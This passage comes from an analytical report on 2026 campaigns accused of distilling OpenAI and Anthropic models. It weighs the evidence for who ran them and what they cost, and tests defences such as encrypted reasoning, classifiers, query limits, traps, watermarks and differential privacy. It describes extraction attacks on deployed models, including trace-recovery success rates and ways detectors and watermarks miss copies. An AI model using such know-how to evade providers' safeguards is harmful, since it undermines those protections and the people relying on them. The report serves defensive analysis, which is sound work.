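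OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes attempts to extract hidden reasoning traces from the company's models. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI recorded 16,000 requests that fitted an extraction pattern, from more than 4,000 users. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* adds that OpenAI found related activity among more than 15,000 users and had stopped all of it by 28 July.

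OpenAI described the attempts as "not necessarily successful". Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* points out that OpenAI gave no success rate and did not identify the models involved. OpenAI's figure of 16,000 requests is not comparable with Anthropic's figure of 23 million exchanges for Moonshot, because OpenAI counted one kind of request over two days and Anthropic counted every exchange it linked to Moonshot over three months.

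### Who sent the queries

A company can accurately count the requests to its own service, but its estimate of a campaign's size also depends on which accounts it attributes to the campaign. When hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of similar prompts about one narrow ability, the apparent purpose is fairly easy to establish, but identifying who sent them takes more inference.

Anthropic said it was highly confident in its February attributions, which it based on IP addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure, and, in some cases, information from other companies that had seen the same actors. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff, and compared the timing of MiniMax's activity with the company's published product plans. Anthropic did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders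 cannot check this evidence.

OpenAI was more cautious. It could not tell whether one actor was behind all the activity, and it linked only a "core cluster" to people associated with Moonshot. It did not say how many of the 15,000 users belonged to that cluster. Still, two competing companies connected Moonshot with attempts to extract reasoning in the same month, so it is less likely that either was mistaken.

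According to DonanımHaber's Turkish report *Anthropic’ten Çinli AI şirketlerine ağır suçlama*, three US agencies, including the NSA and the FBI, also accused six Chinese companies in September of systematically collecting the outputs of American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. This supports the AI companies' claims much more strongly if the agencies had their own evidence than if they relied on what the companies had told them.

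Some evidence comes from published documents rather than logs. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents for *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, published in The Straits Times. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described using about 5,000 selected answers from OpenAI's o1 model to build 10,750 training examples in two languages for a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters. Alibaba researchers wrote in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models.

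These papers show that Chinese developers openly train models on the outputs of American models. They do not confirm the much larger covert campaigns of 2026. Some accusers also overstate what published papers show. In written testimony to Congress in April, Mahmood stated that DeepSeek had used a distillation attack to create R1, and cited a DeepSeek paper that described using external data to improve the model. External data can come from many sources other than a competitor's model.

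### How much the copies gained

None of these companies published a measurement of how much a competitor's model had improved. Anthropic came closest, stating that in its own research, distillation significantly improved the targeted abilities with fewer exchanges than the laboratories had collected. It does not say how many exchanges it used, which models it trained or how large the gains were.

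The published experiments make the claim plausible. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges are almost 190 times the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used to distill R1 successfully. If each answer had 2,000 tokens, the answers would total about 300 billion tokens, or 2% of a 15-trillion-token pre-training set. Gudibande and colleagues had doubted that collecting an enormous set of responses would be feasible. The campaigns suggest that a large company can do so, but they do not suggest that a set of this size would transfer the target's knowledge in addition to its methods.

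*The Distillation Game* (2026) reports a controlled test on a much smaller scale. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, either on reasoning traces from three commercial models or on questions and answers alone. GSM8K contains school-level word problems, and MATH contains harder competition problems.

| Training data | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.76% | 1.01% |
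| Questions and answers only | 3.43% | 11.25% |
| Traces from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.75% | 12.09% |
| Traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.57% | 16.33% |
| Traces from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.78% | 14.83% |

Training on the traces raised scores by about 50 percentage points on the easier problems, compared with training on answers alone, but by only 1 to 5 points on the harder ones. The base model scored so low that some of the improvement may come from learning the answer format the test expects. The gain depends on the task and the base model, so nobody could work it out from the number of exchanges.

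Independent tests show that some of the accused companies' models perform well, but not why. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) ranks twenty models on understanding financial text. Two Claude models came first and second, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 third and Zhipu's GLM 5 fourth, ahead of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tests models on decisions about cancer treatment. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.372, and its full evaluation cost $20.68. GLM-5.1 scored 0.325 for $3.73, and GLM-5 scored 0.322 for $2.07.

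The cancer study ran in May 2026, before the June and July exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Zhipu, so those exchanges cannot have contributed to the scores of GLM-5 or GLM-5.1, although earlier ones might have. Most of the exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba also came too late to train Qwen 3.6-Plus, the version in the study, which was already available in May. Measuring a campaign's effect would require comparing two versions of the same model, one trained with the collected answers and one without, and only the accused companies could do that.

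The same study gives some evidence of how closely the campaigns copied Claude. GLM-5.1 agreed with Qwen 3.6-Plus on 80.1% of verdicts, about as often as with GLM-5. These models formed a cautious group, distinct from the more aggressive closed models. If Zhipu and Alibaba had copied Claude's judgement in every area, their models should have resembled Claude more closely. However, the campaigns mainly targeted coding and reasoning, so the copies might resemble Claude on programming tasks but not on medical ones.

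### How much distillation explains

According to The Straits Times, a US official who knew about talks with Chinese regulators in July said Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have come closer to American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' operations instead called it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and the report gives no measurements that would show which view is correct.

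Moonshot has denied that its Kimi K3 model improved because of distillation. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that the company told Chinese media the gains came from changes to the model's architecture. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in July that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. Even if the denial is true, Moonshot could have collected answers from Claude and still made most of its progress through a better design.

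A delay at Zhipu is indirect evidence that distillation matters. In The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), one anonymous source said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation had helped to delay GLM-5.5, which Zhipu had planned to release in November. Such safeguards would not delay a developer that gained nothing from other companies' models. But according to the same report, Zhipu did release another model, GLM-5.4, that month. The company credits a new design with allowing this 750-billion-parameter model to match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters.

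Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Lin that blocking distillation mainly affects post-training, the later stage in which developers refine a model for particular tasks, and that limits on computing power mainly affect pre-training for new flagship models. This agrees with the earlier experiments, in which the quality of a copy depended heavily on its base model. Distillation may therefore explain a good deal of how quickly a company can improve an existing model, but much less of how it obtained a strong base model.

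### Replies and interests

Most of the accused companies have said little. NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says* reports that Moonshot declined to comment on the September accusations, and that DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond to a request for comment sent outside business hours. Alibaba had not responded to a request for comment on the June letter when Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The companies' silence is weak evidence for or against the accusations, especially if they may face sanctions or lawsuits.

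After the Trump administration accused Moonshot of illegally using Anthropic's technology to build its flagship model, China insisted in July that its AI sector had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). The Commerce Ministry later said that accusations of industrial-scale distillation had "no factual or legal basis" and threatened countermeasures. In July talks with US officials, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no specific commitments.

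Chen and Zhang quote Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute on the AI industry, who accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" and hold back Chinese competitors. Anthropic later named SenseTime among the laboratories it accused. Tian is right that distillation is common throughout the industry, and Anthropic agrees. The dispute is over permission and scale. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their outputs to train competing models.

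Anthropic has both a commercial and a policy interest in these findings. In its February post, it argued that distillation strengthens the case for restricting exports of advanced chips to China, because people unaware of it would see rapid progress by Chinese laboratories as proof that the restrictions had failed. In the June letter, sent the day before a Senate committee hearing, it asked Congress to make it easier for American laboratories to share information about threats, close gaps in the chip restrictions and penalise the laboratories responsible. Export policy can also work against Anthropic. Kundu reports in *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities* that the Commerce Department restricted the company's own Mythos and Fable models two days after the letter.

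Both American companies also have investors to consider. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Accuses Kimi Operator China’s Moonshot AI Of Copying AI Model Reasoning* gives private-market valuations of 1.27 trillion dollars for Anthropic and 922 billion for OpenAI, both of which were moving towards a stock-market listing. Cheap competing models threaten those valuations, and attributing the competitors' progress to copying makes it look less like a lasting threat. But admitting that outsiders can copy a model on this scale could also worry investors. Anthropic itself faces lawsuits from music publishers, who allege that it copied song lyrics without a licence to train Claude. It argues that this was fair use.

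Alibaba has interests at stake too. The Pentagon added it to a list of Chinese military companies on 8 June, and Alibaba sued over the decision two weeks later, according to the Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote in July that covert distillation amounting to theft could lead to sanctions or a place on the Entity List, which restricts a company's access to American technology. By mid-October, the US government had not put any company on that list for distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026).

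### What a campaign would cost at list prices

The reports do not include what any laboratory paid. The next table illustrates the possible cost by applying the formula from the previous section to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, with the same assumed prices per token. Anthropic does not give the average length of an exchange, so the table uses three guesses for it.

| Assumed exchange | Input tokens | Output tokens | Price per exchange | Price of 151 million |
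|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short question, worked answer | 500 | 2,000 | 4.2 cents | 6.3 million dollars |
| Coding task with many files | 20,000 | 2,000 | 12 cents | 18.1 million dollars |
| Short question, long reasoning trace | 500 | 10,000 | 20.2 cents | 30.5 million dollars |

Music Business Worldwide gives two published training costs for comparison. DeepSeek said it spent about $5.6 million training its model, and OpenAI spent more than $100 million on GPT-4. Every estimate in the table is higher than DeepSeek's figure and less than a third of OpenAI's. Both training costs are for older models and may leave out much of the research.

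The fees come on top of the copier's own training costs. In an April White House memo, Michael Kratsios warned that distillation lets foreign companies release products that appear comparable "on select benchmarks at a fraction of the cost", in the words of ASIS International. The limit to select benchmarks matters because a copier saves most on the abilities it targets. Zhipu designed GLM-5.5 with about 3 trillion parameters, and it would still have to pay to pre-train a model that large, however many answers it collected from Claude. Anthropic wrote in February that extraction on this scale requires advanced chips.

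A copier may need far fewer than 151 million exchanges. At the prices in the table, 800,000 examples would cost between $34,000 and $162,000. If Anthropic is right that smaller collections already bring significant gains, the price of queries does little to stop a company that can afford to train a large model.

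## How defences change the attacker's costs

A company that sells access to a model can't make copying impossible, because every useful answer gives a copier some information about the model. It can raise the cost of copying by putting less information in each answer, answering fewer requests, making its answers less useful as training data, or improving its chances of proving the copying afterwards. Some of these defences also make the service worse for honest customers.

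### Less information in each answer

Returning a label instead of probabilities hinders parameter extraction far more than function extraction. In the earlier experiments, exact extraction took about 30 queries per weight when the network returned exact numbers and 395,000 per weight when it returned labels, though the networks were different. Copies of BERT classifiers lost less than one percentage point of accuracy when trained on labels instead of probabilities. Honest users also lose the confidence scores. A doctor who sees only "no disease" can't tell whether the classifier put the probability at 51% or 99%, and so can't decide which scans need a second look.

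For language models, the corresponding defence is to hide the reasoning trace. According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, prominent early research on reasoning had built on Gemini before Google stopped showing users its traces, probably for fear of distillation. Without the traces, researchers lose research material and customers lose a way to check how a model reached its answer.

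Anthropic's developer interface returns Claude's reasoning as encrypted "thinking blocks", which the developer's program sends back with the next message. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the interface now accepts a block only with the same instructions, tools and earlier messages that produced it. The rule covers every developer account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. On four other models, it covers only accounts opened since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic sees the most distillation-related abuse among new accounts. On some models, Claude can read a block only if the account that created it, or a linked one, sends it. This also protects private information in leaked transcripts.

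Some honest developers have to rewrite their software, because a program that shortens a long conversation by summarising its earlier messages, or changes the available tools midway, may now get an error. The developer can drop the affected reasoning, but Claude then works without it and may produce many more output tokens, which the developer pays for. People who use Anthropic's own applications don't have to change anything.

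### What Anthropic claims for its safeguards

According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, Anthropic combined these restrictions with account bans, usage caps, charges for blocked requests and a two-stage classifier that looks for attempts to extract reasoning. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) reports that early evidence suggested distillers harvested around 90 to 99% less data. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* gives the same result as a number of extracted reasoning tokens "10 to 100 times lower" than before, and reports a false-positive rate below 0.1%.

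All of these figures are Anthropic's own. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* points out that they are not an independent audit, and that distillers may still be trying or using other providers even if extraction from Anthropic's platform has fallen. Anthropic can presumably count only the extraction it recognises, so any it missed would make the fall look larger than it was. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that the company also admits it does not know how long the safeguards will hold.

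Even a 99% reduction could leave a large company with enough data. Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba. If a reduction of 90% to 99% applied equally to those exchanges, between 1.5 and 15 million would remain, which is more than the 800,000 examples DeepSeek used to distil R1.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports a similar internal test. In 54.0% of attempts, automated attacks on GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards recovered the reasoning the model had produced while answering an earlier prompt. The rate was 0.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra with updated safeguards. If attempts succeed independently at those rates, an attacker needs an average of about 500 attempts per trace instead of about two. At the 20.2 cents assumed earlier for an exchange with a long trace, the expected cost per trace rises from 37 cents to 101 dollars. OpenAI tested its own models with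 its own attacks, so this result does not confirm Anthropic's.

Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests even when Claude produces no answer. None of the reports includes the price. To calculate when such a charge would matter, suppose that the safeguards block 99 of every 100 requests and that Anthropic charges only for the input, at the prices assumed earlier.

| Request | Price of one successful exchange | Charge for 99 blocked requests | Total |
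|---|---|---|---|
| 500 input tokens, 10,000 output tokens | 20.2 cents | 19.8 cents | 40 cents |
| 20,000 input tokens, 2,000 output tokens | 12 cents | 7.92 dollars | 8.04 dollars |

The charge doubles the price of a trace obtained with a short question, which a large company could easily afford, but it multiplies the price of a long coding exchange by 67. For most copiers, the lost volume is probably a bigger problem than the fees.

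Defences can also block honest customers. If the false-positive rate applies to single requests, a rate of 0.1% would block 1,000 of every million honest ones. If one request in 1,000 were an extraction attempt and the classifier caught them all, about half of the blocked requests would come from honest customers. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* argues that Anthropic's earlier safeguards often flagged harmless requests. It also describes a milder response in Claude Fable 5, which passes requests flagged as distillation to an Opus model and informs the user. Defences also cost Anthropic revenue, since it says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic.

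### Fewer answers

A query limit helps only if it is lower than the number of queries a copier needs. The table gives the results of the query-budget test mentioned earlier, from the October 2026 benchmark by Liu and colleagues. The table includes SODA, an attack that trains the copy to prefer the target's responses to its own.

| Attack | Accuracy, 100 queries | 1,000 | 10,000 | Similarity, 100 queries | 1,000 | 10,000 |
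|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on full responses | 60.70% | 61.10% | 60.54% | 0.343 | 0.337 | 0.139 |
| SODA | 60.86% | 61.12% | 61.44% | 0.344 | 0.338 | 0.159 |
| Model Leeching | 61.68% | 61.05% | 56.30% | 0.337 | 0.073 | −0.009 |
| QEDKS | 59.88% | 59.10% | 57.69% | 0.350 | 0.349 | 0.350 |

Using a hundred times as many queries improved accuracy in only one case, by 0.58 percentage points, and never improved similarity. The copies trained on full responses also became more repetitive, with about 46% of the four-token sequences in their answers repeating earlier ones at 10,000 queries, compared with 12% at 1,000. Liu and colleagues did not retune the trainable part of the copies for each query budget, so the extra responses might have helped more with better training.

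Query limits can still hinder a copier, especially when the target can do much that the base model cannot. The copies' base model could probably answer many of the test questions already. In the s1 experiment, which aimed at harder mathematics, training on all 59,000 examples worked much better than training on a random 1,000.

Limits and identity checks also affect honest customers. A hospital that tests a model on 50,000 questions sends as many requests as a small copying campaign. Identity checks take away customers' anonymity, and some customers may be unable to provide the documents. Companies use these checks because limits on single accounts do little if the company can't tell which accounts belong together. Anthropic found that the variety of accounts in Moonshot's campaign made the coordination harder to see.

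Detectors are meant to distinguish attackers from legitimate customers by their queries. Liu and colleagues tested three detectors, which examined queries in groups of 50. They calibrated each detector on 16 groups of legitimate queries, then tested it on four more legitimate groups and 20 groups from each attack. The next table shows the share of groups each detector flagged.

| Detector | Training on full responses | QEDKS | Honest queries |
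|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| SEAT | 5% | 100% | 0% |
| PRADA | 5% | 0% | 25% |

MMD and SEAT detected QEDKS every time because it uses templates and follow-ups to expand three starting questions into nearly 1,000 queries that don't resemble ordinary traffic. They almost never detected the other attack. The false-alarm rates are very uncertain because they are based on only four honest groups, and PRADA's 25% means it wrongly flagged one of them. A detector that wrongly flags half of all honest groups would still have a 6% chance of flagging none of the four.

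### Less useful answers

A provider can also change the answers so that a model learns less from them. Liu and colleagues tested three such defences on a Qwen target with 72 billion parameters and a copy with 7 billion, using 1,000 queries. ADS chooses the target's tokens using a second model's estimate of what would harm a copy's training. DOGe retrains the last layer to produce text that is harder to learn from. Trace Rewriting uses a language model to rewrite each complete answer before the service sends it. The table shows the copies' accuracy.

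| Attack | No defence | ADS | DOGe | Trace Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on full responses | 57.62% | 56.79% | 56.55% | 57.28% |
| QEDKS | 63.34% | 59.83% | 63.77% | 62.56% |
| SODA | 57.68% | 58.26% | 57.48% | 57.09% |

Only ADS against QEDKS had a substantial effect, reducing the copy's accuracy by 3.5 points. Trace Rewriting was the only defence that lowered accuracy against all three attacks, but by less than one point each time. In two cases, a defence made the copy slightly more accurate. A provider that doesn't know which attack to expect could not rely on any of the three defences.

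Dai and Dong (2026), in *Let Them Steal*, tried to waste the attacker's queries. Their system, Knowledge Trap, holds 1,500 concepts per field that are real but useless for the task, such as humoral pathology, the abandoned theory that disease comes from an imbalance of bodily fluids. They chose the concepts by training a test model on candidates and keeping those that barely changed its performance. The system gives every session a suspicion score and, once the score passes a threshold, adds a sentence to each answer that mentions one of these concepts. Each concept is linked to three others, so an attacker who asks about one gets a correct answer that points to more useless concepts.

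The attacker had 500 queries to the target, GPT-4.1, to train a Llama model with 8 billion parameters as a copy. The table shows the copy's average agreement with the target on five medical, financial and legal tests, and the loss of accuracy for ordinary users.

| Defence | Agreement | Loss for ordinary users |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0% | 0.0% |
| PRADA (query detection) | 43.6% | 0.4% |
| DRW (watermark) | 43.1% | 4.8% |
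| Output perturbation | 42.6% | 2.1% |
| HoneypotNet (an earlier trap) | 42.4% | 1.5% |
| Knowledge Trap | 37.8% | 0.0% |

Knowledge Trap reduced agreement by 6.2 percentage points, about four times as much as the next best defence. On the medical test MedQA, agreement fell from 62.3% to 54.1%. Output perturbation, which adds noise to the answers, raised agreement on the financial test FinQA from 28.4% to 33.7% and made the service worse for everyone else.

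Dai and Dong's result depends on an attacker who knows nothing about the defence, has a fixed query budget, and picks each new question from concepts in earlier answers, preferring those where the copy's predictions are least certain. In a run of 200 queries, the system detected this attacker at the fifth query, and 90.5% of the later queries went to useless concepts. On the medical tests, the defence reduced agreement by 11.3 points with 1,000 queries but by only 8.1 with 2,000, as the attacker began to exhaust the trap. Dai and Dong expect less benefit against attackers who choose questions differently, so it is uncertain whether the trap would have hindered the commercial campaigns of 2026.

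The evidence of zero loss for ordinary users is also limited. None of the 8,242 questions from the same five tests triggered the trap, but exam questions are a narrow sample of what customers ask. In a separate check on heavy legitimate users, 95% of suspicion scores were at most 0.57, just below the threshold of 0.6. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 flagged 1.3% of the honest questions. Raising it to 0.7 delayed detection until the 115th query, and agreement on MedQA was 63.7%, no lower than without the defence. A customer whom the system flags by mistake would get answers with irrelevant remarks at the end.

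### Proof after the fact

Watermarks and fingerprints do not make copying more expensive. They raise the risk that a copier will later face a lawsuit or sanctions. To watermark text, a provider uses a secret key and the last few tokens to select part of the vocabulary, then makes the selected tokens slightly more likely. In the version Liu and colleagues call Radioactivity, the key selects a quarter of the vocabulary and adds 2 to each selected token's logit. If the probabilities were spread evenly, the selected tokens would then appear

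$$\frac{0.25\,e^2}{0.25\,e^2 + 0.75} \approx 71\%$$

of the time instead of 25%. The effect on real text is weaker, because often only one token fits. A copy trained on this text may pick up the same preference, which the provider can test for using the key.

Liu and colleagues trained copies on watermarked and unmarked responses and calculated a p-value for each copy. The p-value is the probability of finding evidence at least as strong if the copy had not learned from watermarked text, so a small value is evidence that it did.

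| Attack | Copy trained on unmarked responses | Copy trained on watermarked responses |
|---|---|---|
| Training on full responses | 0.355 | 0.324 |
| SODA | 0.0275 | 0.177 |
| QEDKS | 0.000000026 | 0.000000025 |

The watermarked copies from the first two attacks show no convincing signal. For QEDKS, the test finds equally strong, seemingly overwhelming evidence in the watermarked copy and in the copy that never saw a watermark, so a court that relied on it could convict an innocent developer. The other two watermarks did no better. GINSEW's signal was about 24 times stronger in the marked QEDKS copy than in the unmarked one, but an unmarked SODA copy scored higher than either. ADFP produced almost no signal.

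The watermarks changed the copies' accuracy by less than 0.7 points. Honest users may lose more than the copiers, because the provider no longer always chooses the best word. Dai and Dong measured a 4.8% loss for a different watermark, the largest in their comparison.

Fingerprinting does not require changing the model's answers. DuFFin, the method in the benchmark, tests a suspect model on 508 questions and counts how often it picks the target's answer. The three copies matched the target on 25% to 47% of questions, while four models that had not been trained on its answers matched it on 28% to 71%. The highest score came from a smaller Qwen model by the target's developer, perhaps because the two models had similar training. Agreement with a target is therefore poor evidence of copying unless the accuser can rule out a common origin.

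### Making neurons hard to tell apart

Exact parameter extraction gives a developer something else to interfere with. The attacks on ReLU networks rely on matching weight vectors to tell which kinks belong to the same neuron. A developer can train the network so that neurons in the same layer have similar weights, by adding a term to the loss:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L + \mu \sum_{i<j} \lVert w_i - w_j \rVert^2.$$

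Here $L$ is the ordinary loss, $w_i$ holds the input weights of neuron $i$, and $\mu$ sets how strongly training pulls the neurons' weights together. Two neurons with weights (2, −1, 0.5) and (1, 1, 0) add $1 + 4 + 0.25 = 5.25$ to the sum. If training moves the weights to (1.6, −0.1, 0.3) and (1.5, 0, 0.2), the neurons add only 0.03. The attacker may then mistake kinks from two neurons for kinks from one, which causes errors in the recovered layer and in every later layer that depends on it.

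The finished network takes no longer to run, so customers notice the defence only if it lowers accuracy. That can happen if $\mu$ is too large, because neurons with nearly the same weights detect nearly the same thing. The defence does not hinder function extraction, because an attacker can train a copy on the target's outputs without separating the target's neurons.

### Protecting the training data

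Defences for training data are meant to keep individual examples out of the model's outputs. The simplest is deduplication, which removes repeated passages before training. Users lose little except some ability to get exact quotations of famous texts. The model may still memorize a passage that occurs only once.

Differential privacy offers a guarantee. It limits how much any single record can change the result of training. If $M$ is the training procedure and $D$ and $D'$ are datasets that differ in one record, then for every set of possible outcomes $S$,

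$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[M(D') \in S].$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger protection. The developer provides this protection by capping each example's influence on every training step and adding random noise. Practical versions usually allow a small probability of exceeding the bound set by $\varepsilon$.

Suppose a model trained without someone's telephone number would produce it by chance once in a million attempts. Under differential privacy with $\varepsilon = 1$, including the number in one training record can raise this to at most 2.7 in a million. If ten records contain it, the limit rises to $e^{10}$ (about 22,000) times the original probability, or 2.2%. Differential privacy therefore works much better after deduplication. The noise added during training makes the model less accurate, especially on cases with few training examples.

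A developer can also compare each response with the training text and withhold long matches. This blocks some legitimate quotations, such as the text of a law or a public-domain poem.

None of these measures prevents function extraction, because the function is what the training examples have in common, and the developer has to preserve it for the model to be useful. If the developer adds noise when training the one-parameter model from earlier, which doubles its input, the weight might be 2.1 instead of 2. An attacker can then learn even less about the original data points, but can still get the entire function from a single query, since the input 1 returns 2.1. An output filter has nothing to block when a film-review classifier answers only "positive" or "negative", yet Krishna and colleagues could train a copy on those answers. If differential privacy makes the classifier less accurate,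 both the copier and the paying customers get a slightly worse model.
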